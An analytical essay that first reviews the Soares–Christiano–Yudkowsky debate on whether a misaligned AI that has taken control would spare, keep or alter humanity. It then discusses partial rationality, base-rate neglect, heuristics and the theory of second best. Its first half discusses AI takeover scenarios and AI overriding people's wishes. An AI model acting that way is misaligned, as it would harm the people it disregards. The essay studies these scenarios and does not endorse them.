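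Soares gives several reasons to expect that an AI won't develop kindness as humans did. Kindness probably helped our ancestors by making them easier to trust, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could read, could have done the same. Even a mind that adopted other people's goals would have to decide how many to adopt, how long to stay patient, and how to deal with cheats. Different answers could produce something that people would not recognise as nice. Humans may feel one another's pain because they imagine other minds with the same machinery that they use to understand their own. An AI's mind may be so unlike a human's that it could picture someone in pain without feeling anything like pain itself.

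He thinks reflection would be a further danger. An AI that was kind only to smiling people in front of its camera might notice the inconsistency and give up kindness altogether instead of becoming kind to everyone.

Christiano replies that a long list of things that made humans kind is not evidence that humans are unusually kind. If a single factor were responsible, humans might have been extremely lucky. If ten independent factors each contributed a little, luck would tend to average out. When each factor varies by σ from one kind of mind to another, their average varies by only

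σ / √10 ≈ 0.32σ

So other minds should differ from us less than the list suggests. Training would also push an AI toward kindness, because the AI learns to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and because being kind to its users is a very good way to succeed in training. Christiano adds that he is talking about such small amounts of kindness that neither evolution nor training would create much pressure to remove them.

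One opposing argument partly persuades him. Evolution shaped human desires while our ancestors were not very clever, and had little time to adjust them afterwards. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so they could train its kindness away, but only if kindness was a real disadvantage during training. An AI trained mainly to please people has less to gain by losing its kindness than one trained to win contests against other AIs. Competition after training could also remove kindness. If many AIs fought over resources, those that used none on humans would have a slight advantage, though a patient AI could wait until the contest was over before using any on them.

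Christiano has the better argument on the narrow question of whether an AI would be completely indifferent. Soares shows that human kindness had particular causes, but that is no reason to think other minds lack causes of their own. We have much less reason to agree on what those causes would produce.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Part of the case for hope is that sparing humanity would be cheap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out the price. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect all its light and considers leaving a hole for Earth. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight that reaches Earth is

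πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to everyone who asks. He would have to want to. Even if he gave away $77 at random until he had nothing left, he would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

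Yudkowsky's figure is a share of the Sun's output, whereas Christiano's is a share of everything the AI has, so Yudkowsky's figure alone can't show whether a trillionth of kindness would be enough. The two totals are the same only while the AI has one star. If it had a thousand stars like the Sun, Earth's sunlight would be a thousand times smaller as a share of the total. The table shows how many times over each level of kindness could cover Earth's sunlight.

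| Share of resources spent on kindness | AI with only the Sun | AI with 1,000 such stars |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2,200 | 2.2 million |
| One in a billion | 2.2 | 2,200 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0022 | 2.2 |

An AI with a human level of kindness could therefore easily spare Earth's sunlight. An AI that gave only a trillionth of its resources to kindness would need about 450 stars before that share covered the sunlight. Christiano similarly allows that, at a trillionth, it may matter whether an AI leaves people alive or only stores their brains and runs them again later, but at a billionth he doesn't think people would have to die at all.

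Even a trillionth of one star's output would be a lot of power for other purposes. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion people going. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that. An AI willing to move people somewhere more compact could keep them alive with much less power than Earth receives as sunlight. An AI that wanted to expand quickly might also have to slow down to keep Earth habitable. Christiano thinks the delay would be about a month, and for an AI in a great hurry, that delay might be a greater loss than the sunlight.

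Christiano's unit has another complication. He suggests measuring kindness by how much of its resources an agent would spend on helping the weak, but also by how heavily it weighs that concern, or by what fraction of its parts are kind. These can give very different answers. Suppose that an AI gives kindness a weight ε and its main goal the rest, and let k be its spending on kindness and x its spending on the main goal. If its utility is

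(1 − ε) ln x + ε ln k

it will spend exactly the share ε on kindness. But if it adds x and k without the logarithms, it will spend everything on whichever brings more utility per unit, and a weight of a trillionth will usually buy nothing. Christiano's case is strongest if we take his numbers as what the AI would actually spend. Understood that way, they already assume that its kindness leads to action.

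Yudkowsky offers the sunlight calculation as an answer to people who say that the solar system is so large that an AI won't need Earth, and he says explicitly that it answers only this argument. It works because having a lot of money doesn't give anyone a reason to spend it on something they don't want. It does very little to answer Christiano, who has argued that an AI might want to spare people. If it does, the fact that sparing them would take so little sunlight supports his argument.

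### Caring about something near humans

Soares's better answer to Christiano is that an AI could care about people and still give them nothing like what they want. He grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that the AI would do it in the right way. It might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people used their wishes without harming themselves. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

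He and Yudkowsky extend the list on If Anyone Builds It. Suppose an AI learned from its training data to care about "free people getting what they want." It might grant any wish within a small budget of energy and matter until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or keep people apart so that they couldn't harm one another. It might satisfy their wishes for revenge as readily as their wishes for love. Or it might copy their minds into a simulation and leave them alone, letting the first few to master the system rule everyone else until the stars went out.

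Soares doesn't think humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship. He suspects that if we met young aliens, we would teach them about friendship and leave many of their actual desires unfulfilled. An agent can therefore neglect a small concern, even one that takes few resources to satisfy, because it prefers to spend them on something similar. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that an AI that cared about human-like minds might prefer to create ideal ones and see no reason to favour existing people.

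Christiano finds this a misleading picture of how caring works. Ordinary people trying to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated it, and they could ask first. Respect for other people's choices is a common part of kindness, and an AI could learn that people don't want to die without working out what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Soares answers that things could go wrong more gradually. People might agree to each change in a long series and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start, just as a teenager with enough power might permanently commit himself to a foolish philosophy.

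This reply to Soares is convincing about murder, since nearly everyone would object to it clearly and in advance, but much less convincing about slower kinds of harm, where the people affected may never object. During the exchange, Soares also came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them.

Christiano also concedes that it is "totally plausible" that an AI would care about what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with the humans' own preferences. He argues only against the idea that it would not care at all. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness might not also have a trillionth of some uglier human trait, such as pleasure in an enemy's suffering. Christiano thinks that training favours spite in AIs far less than evolution favoured it in humans, because an AI gains little from it in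 training, but he includes preferences like this in his 50 per cent.

The cows he mentions are an awkward example for the same reason. People spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend far more on raising animals for meat, milk and eggs. A cow that knew only that humans cared about her a little would be wrong to expect a good life, because her life also depends on what else they want from her.

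The probability that people do well under a misaligned AI is therefore the product of three probabilities: that it cares about them at all, that it cares in a way they could accept, and that none of its other goals outweighs that care. If, for illustration, these were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, each conditional on the ones before it, the product would be about 0.14. Christiano's argument from diverse shards mostly raises the first probability, Soares's objections concern the second, and the cow example concerns the third.

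Neither side thinks that a little kindness in an AI would save most of the future's potential value. Christiano says that handing the universe to AI would be a grave decision even if nobody died. Yudkowsky and Soares say that keeping only a millionth or a billionth of the universe for people would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. A few billion people could live long and happy lives on that share, but the rest of the universe could still be as worthless as the one described in *Value is Fragile*.

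## What partial rationality achieves and where it fails

Nobody reasons perfectly, yet people cure diseases and land probes on other planets. Evidently, gaps in reasoning often do less harm than Yudkowsky expects from gaps in an AI's values. He says imperfect reasoning works at all because it contains some Bayes-structure, his name for whatever in a thought process moves belief in the direction that probability theory requires.

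### How a mind gains information

*Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is some part of the world and M is the state of a mind, then

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows M. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

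A mind that starts with no information about S and later has ten bits could narrow 1,024 equally likely possibilities down to one. Yudkowsky argues that such a mind must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the right direction. Otherwise its success would be a coincidence as improbable as hot water turning into ice cubes and electricity. When a mind keeps arriving at the truth, Yudkowsky looks for hidden Bayesian inference, much as an engineer would look for a hidden battery if a wheel kept turning without any visible source of power.

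This is a weak existence claim, because it requires only that some process moved in the right direction on some occasion. Even a thermometer meets that requirement, since its reading has mutual information with the air temperature.

One reader objected that a brain might grow with accurate beliefs already in place, because evolution had removed the animals whose beliefs were wrong. Another replied that natural selection itself resembles Bayesian inference, with gene frequencies acting as probabilities. This reply preserves Yudkowsky's argument, but it places the inference in the evolution of the species rather than in the individual, so a child who fears snakes may be right about them without having reasoned well.

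Yudkowsky sets a much higher standard for explaining a mental ability, such as how people learn what words mean. The explanation must account for every part that does useful work. He compares a complete explanation to the Holy Grail, and wants "the entire Grail, without any parts missing". He doesn't claim that a mind needs every part before it can learn anything.

### Reading a test result the wrong way

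A medical test shows how a mind can have part of the method. The disease affects 1 per cent of people, and the test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy people. A man who tests positive remembers the 90 per cent and concludes that he has a 90 per cent chance of being ill. By Bayes' rule, his chance is only 9.2 per cent. He has ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

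He is right to be more worried than before the test, but he is far too worried. He has part of the method, since he treats a positive result as evidence of illness, but he lacks the part for working out how much the result should change his mind.

The same habit can even move his estimate in the wrong direction. Before the test, his chance of illness was 1 per cent. If he tests negative, he may remember that 10 per cent of ill people test negative and raise his estimate to 10 per cent, when it should fall to about 0.1 per cent.

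His answers still carry all the information in the test. He says 90 per cent after one result and 10 per cent after the other, so anyone who hears him can work out which result he had. Knowing the result reduces the uncertainty about whether he is ill from 0.081 bits to an average of 0.055. A perfect reasoner would get the same 0.026 bits from it, so we can't use mutual information to tell them apart, even though his answers are badly wrong.

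To compare their accuracy, we can count illness as 1 and health as 0, subtract the person's estimate, and square the difference. Lower scores are better.

| How the person judges | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Ignores the base rate | 90% | 10% | 0.082 |
| Uses Bayes' rule | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0.0092 |

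A woman who threw her result away unread would be about eight times as accurate as the man by this measure, even though he uses evidence. But he can pick out the 981 people in 10,000 who should have a second test, which she can't, and he would become more accurate than her as soon as he learned about base rates.

### Whether everything is Bayesian

Another reader of the essay objected that people can express anything in Bayesian terms, just as they can in the programming language C. Nobody concludes from this that the universe is a C program. If every useful habit can be redescribed as Bayesian, calling a habit Bayesian may reveal little about it.

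Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He admits that knowing that a form of thinking is Bayesian isn't very helpful without knowing how, and he calls such knowledge a "password". One of his defenders went further and claimed that a C program can turn correct data into garbage but Bayesian reasoning can't. Someone else pointed out that it can if it starts with a bad prior. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

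The man with the positive test answered 90 per cent, which is what Bayes' rule would give someone who believed that 47 per cent of people had the disease. If we may choose his prior after hearing his answer, we can describe almost any answer as perfectly Bayesian. The only Bayesian answer is 9.2 per cent if we fix the prior at 1 per cent beforehand. So the claim that someone reasons partly by Bayes' rule is informative only when we settle the prior independently of the person's answer.

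### When a simple rule does better

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has a more practical objection. He thinks that people should use a toolbox of simple rules, each suited to certain environments, even if the rules sometimes lead to inconsistent answers. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes one of them, called take-the-best, which can help someone judge which of two cities is larger. The person thinks of cues, such as having an airport or being a national capital, and ranks them by their validity:

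validity = pairs in which the cue favours the larger city / pairs in which it favours either city

She then checks the best cue. If it favours one city, she names that city and ignores everything else she knows. If it doesn't, she moves on to the next cue.

Ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate when there are few past cases to learn from. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a method into two parts, apart from noise that no method can remove:

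error = bias² + variance

A method's bias is how far off its answers are on average, and its variance is how much they would change with a different sample of cases. Expected squared error, leaving aside noise in the cases themselves, is the square of the bias plus the variance. A careful method that weighs twenty cues might have no bias but a variance of 9, because it fits accidents in the sample as if they were real patterns, so its error would be 9. A crude rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 would have an error of 4 + 1 = 5.

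An obvious weakness of take-the-best is that a single strong cue outweighs any number of others. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* considers a repair in which the person keeps checking cues until one city is two ahead. In the example below, a higher number on a cue suggests a larger city, and the best cues come first.

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
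| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between A and B, cue 2 favours B, but the next three favour A, so A wins. B beats C in a similar way. But between C and A, the first two cues both favour C, and the person stops there. Her judgements are therefore circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

These beliefs can't all be true, but she may still be right more often than someone whose beliefs are consistent. If the true order is A, B, C, two of her three judgements are correct, while someone who consistently ranked the cities C, B, A would be wrong about every pair. The article does not measure how much accuracy the repair adds, but argues that it should add some, because a rule that requires a large enough lead ends up simply counting cues, and in many settings this has predicted about as well as standard statistical methods.

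Similarly, according to the article, someone with a larger toolbox of rules is more likely to have a suitable one for each problem, but two of the rules may give different answers to the same question. A person who always used a single rule would avoid that inconsistency but would often use the wrong rule.

### Tools and laws

Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this kind in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. He distinguishes tools, which are methods people can carry out, from laws, which are true whether or not anyone can use them. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, even if nobody inside can find it. A walker with a poor memory might do best to keep her left hand on the wall, which gets her out if connected walls join the entrance to the exit.

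Yudkowsky adds that even if the owner of the maze truthfully told her that the shortest path lies to the right, she might still be wiser to turn left. If she crosses to another wall just once, she could circle an island of walls that never reaches the exit. But because she knows a shortest path exists, she also knows she could improve on her rule, perhaps by writing a phone app that maps the maze.

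For beliefs, the law is that no other way of responding to evidence has a better expected score than Bayes' rule. If the chance of illness is p and someone puts it at q, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p. The formula applies to take-the-best as it does to any other method, just as the limit on heat engine efficiency applies even to engines whose designers don't know about it. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that nobody can use directly but that can serve as a standard for comparing other methods.

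The standard still doesn't specify which method to use. *The fourth book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of Yudkowsky's views, concludes that people should think about how closely they approximate the optimal Bayesian theorems instead of about tricks for particular problems. The walker in the maze is a counterexample if closeness means copying the ideal step by step, since a single correct turn could trap her. The summary is more plausible if closeness refers to results. Julia Galef takes a similar view in an exchange that Yudkowsky quotes. She thinks that one model of reasoning is correct in theory, that no single rule can approximate it in practice, and that people can look for collections of tricks that bring them closer.

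Gigerenzer's rules are consistent with Yudkowsky's law, and Yudkowsky doesn't tell people to abandon them. But the difficult part of the formula is p, which came from known frequencies in the medical example but has to be guessed when someone compares two unfamiliar cities. A person who reasons flawlessly from bad guesses can do worse than one who checks for an airport. People can use the law afterwards to explain why the simple rule worked, but they usually have to learn from experience where it will work.

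### Why correcting one mistake can make things worse

In *Incremental Progress and the Valley*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the theorems about ideal reasoning apply only to reasoning that is ideal throughout. He says there is no "companion theorem" that each step towards the ideal is an improvement, and that such a theorem would be false.

For example, suppose a man has two biases. He thinks the disease is ten times rarer than it is, and that the test gives a false alarm for only 1 per cent of healthy people, when the real figure is 9 per cent. He applies Bayes' rule correctly to both mistaken numbers.

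| Share of people he thinks are ill | False alarms he expects | His estimate after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8.3% |
| 1% (correct) | 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 1% (correct) | 9% (correct) | 9.2% |

His two mistakes nearly cancel, so he begins close to the right answer. Correcting either of them alone takes him further away, and he benefits only when he corrects both. (After a negative result, all four estimates are about 0.1 per cent or less, so the positive results decide the comparison.)

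LessWrong's *Valley of Bad Rationality* explains the rationalist term for a period in which learning about rationality makes beginners worse off, before further learning eventually leaves them better off than when they started.

Economists had proved a more general result half a century earlier. To reach a Pareto optimum, where nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, an economy has to meet several conditions at once. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition cannot be met, the others are in general no longer desirable, even if they can still be met. They add, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The second best* (2011), that an economy that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

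A polluting monopoly is a simple example. The ideal town would have several competing paint makers and a charge for the damage they do to the river. In the actual town one company makes all the paint and nobody can charge it for the damage. Each barrel costs $2 to make and does $4 of damage, and buyers value successive barrels less and less, from $10 downwards by $1 a barrel. Treating the quantity Q as continuous, the net benefit to the town, including the company's profit, is

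W = 4Q − Q²/2

The monopolist makes the most profit by selling four barrels, which gives the town a net benefit of $8. If the town breaks up the monopoly, competition lowers the price to $2 and raises sales to eight barrels, and the net benefit falls to zero. Breaking up the monopoly meets one more condition of the ideal but leaves the town worse off, because the high price had been limiting the pollution.

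Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem doesn't prove that people should stop trying to reason better. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, by the philosopher David Wiens, argues that the mathematics applies well beyond economics, but that its implications are more specific than people usually suppose. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains some of the limits. The theorem is about the ratios between competing quantities, such as hours of work and hours in the forest. It applies when the quantities are not separable, meaning roughly that the value of more of one depends on how much there is of another. The man's two biases are similar in that their effects multiply, but they don't compete for anything, so his example is only a parallel.

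Schwarz also describes when it makes sense to get as close to an ideal as possible. If the features we measure are good in themselves, their values simply add up, and more of each is always better, then the best state we can reach is also the closest to the ideal. If any of these conditions fails, the closest state may not be the best. For example, a town that can't afford a bridge all the way across a river may prefer a short fishing pier to a bridge that stops one metre from the far bank.

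Someone who doesn't know which of these situations she is in still has to decide what to do. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers with too little information should set up the ideal conditions wherever they can. *Generality Versus Context-Specificity* replies that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving things as they are, and that under more realistic assumptions every decision depends on its context. People who want to correct their reasoning face much the same problem. The man with two biases had to know about both to tell whether correcting one would help.

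### Learning about bias

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a harmful improvement is learning about bias. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (April 2007), he recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99 per cent confident are right only about 70 per cent of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with, and she replied, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

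Yudkowsky worries that people will remember a list of biases when they hear an argument they dislike and forget it when they hear one they like. He cites research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which people spent more effort attacking arguments against their political views than arguments for them. Those who knew more about politics were more prone to this, apparently because they could think of more objections. Yudkowsky notes that information never has negative expected value for a perfect Bayesian, but a person who applies her knowledge of biases only to her opponents can end up more confident and less accurate.

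However, Taber and Lodge's result is about knowledge of politics, and Yudkowsky's evidence about knowledge of biases consists of people he has met. One reader observed that a person can use almost any knowledge selectively. An investor who understands the stock market can use that knowledge to explain away every sign that his shares will fall, but few people would advise him to understand the market less. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* suggests that knowledge of biases may be worse because it is easy to accuse an opponent of a bias in a way that looks relevant and damages his case even when the accusation is false, and much harder to do this with mathematics.

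Some training seems to help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, SamiM reports a study in which a 30-minute video reduced three biases by 19 per cent, and a 60-minute game reduced them further. One was the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in others and not in oneself, which is the fault Yudkowsky worries about most. But SamiM was somewhat suspicious of the result and could not find standard tests for these biases, so the study is weak evidence that people reason better in their own lives afterwards. Yudkowsky still teaches the subject, but he now warns people about one-sided scepticism before he tells them that experts are overconfident.

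He gives several reasons for continuing through the valley. Someone who refuses one step also gives up the later steps that depend on it. Surveys that find religious people happier compare the average believer with the average atheist, so they can't show how happy a person could become after much more practice in rationality. In his experience, people who have corrected enough of their other mistakes gain from reasoning better. He admits that this isn't guaranteed, and quotes a reader whose girlfriend left him after he lost his faith and who had been miserable for six months.

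People who believe in the valley can also use it to explain away bad results. If a student of rationality is worse off after a year, they can always say that he hasn't gone far enough. The idea is testable only if they say beforehand how long the valley is or which skills a person needs to leave it.

### When becoming less incoherent does help

The philosopher Julia Staffel has found conditions under which moving closer to ideal rationality guarantees a benefit. She studies credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, her credences are incoherent because they should add up to 1.

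Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, starts from a weakness in the usual theory, which distinguishes only between perfect coherence and its absence. It therefore puts this woman in the same class as someone whose two credences are both 0.99. One way to measure the difference is by a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. The woman would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so she would lose 20 cents either way. Another way is to measure how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones, which are 0.5 and 0.5.

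| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Guaranteed loss | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | $0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.55 halves her guaranteed loss and makes her more accurate whatever the weather. Staffel (2018) generalizes this point in *Unsettled Thoughts*, showing that, with a suitable measure of distance from coherence, reducing incoherence improves accuracy in every possible world. So becoming more coherent can benefit her even if she never becomes fully coherent.

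The last row of the table shows why the direction matters. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent, but if the day stays dry, they are less accurate than the woman's original 0.6 and 0.6. The guarantee covers only some ways of becoming more coherent, such as moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences.

Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts most of Staffel's approach but makes a small correction. He agrees that being open to a guaranteed loss is a defect, but he thinks avoiding one is not the main thing that makes credences good guides to action. A man with coherent credences who is certain that it never rains in Scotland will still be unprepared when it rains there.

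Staffel's result is compatible with the case for simple rules. The woman who compared three cities could keep using her rule and then adjust her confidence. If she has a credence of 0.8 in each of her three judgements, her credences add up to 2.4, but at most two of the judgements can be true. The nearest coherent credences are two-thirds each. Changing to these reduces her total squared error from 0.72 to 0.67 if the true order is A, B, C, and from 1.32 to 1 if it is C, B, A. She can make this change without knowing which judgement is wrong, but she has to notice that the three conflict, which becomes much harder with thousands of beliefs formed over many years.

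Incoherence also interferes with learning from evidence. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) points out that the usual rule for updating is not defined for someone whose credences are incoherent. Suppose the woman with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain sees dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. If she doubles the odds of 0.6 to 0.6, her new credence in rain is 0.67. If she instead takes the chance of no rain to be 1 − 0.6 and doubles the odds of 0.6 to 0.4, it is 0.75. For a coherent person the two calculations always agree. The paper uses an argument from guaranteed losses to work out what a good plan for learning should look like when they disagree.

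### Why missing values are harder to find

Staffel can prove these results because good reasoning has a compact standard, Bayes' rule, which fits on one line. A statistician who hears the man say 90 per cent can tell him that he left out the figure of 1 per cent. Human values have no such compact standard. Yudkowsky draws this contrast at the end of *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. The ideal heat engine and the ideal update both rest on simpler facts, but he supposes that no deeper fact of nature lies beneath Fun Theory, his account of what would make a future worth living in.

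*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes a theorem showing that the minimum communication agents need in order to agree grows in proportion to the number of values. The paper concludes that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable even for agents with unlimited computing power. This assumes that someone can say what the values are and count them, which no one can do.

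People can also correct their beliefs by seeing what happens, in a way that they can't correct their values. The woman knows by evening whether it rained, and Staffel's guarantee depends on there being a fact about that. The woman who decided after a wedding to maximise joy did discover her mistake at a funeral, but only because she already valued grief.

Bayes' rule is an incomplete standard for reasoning because it doesn't supply the prior, but evidence can make up for a poor one. If a patient keeps testing positive for a disease, and the results are independent, someone who starts with a 1 per cent estimate that the patient has it reaches 9.2 per cent after one test, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. Someone who wrongly starts at 50 per cent is 82 percentage points too high after the first test, but only about 1 point too high after the fourth.

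This doesn't work for a prior of exactly zero. A doctor who is certain that the disease doesn't exist multiplies zero by ten after every positive test and never changes her mind. She is like a mind with a missing value, which more facts may never supply. But a colleague who knows Bayes' rule can find the zero in her calculation and tell her that it is why no test result changes her mind.
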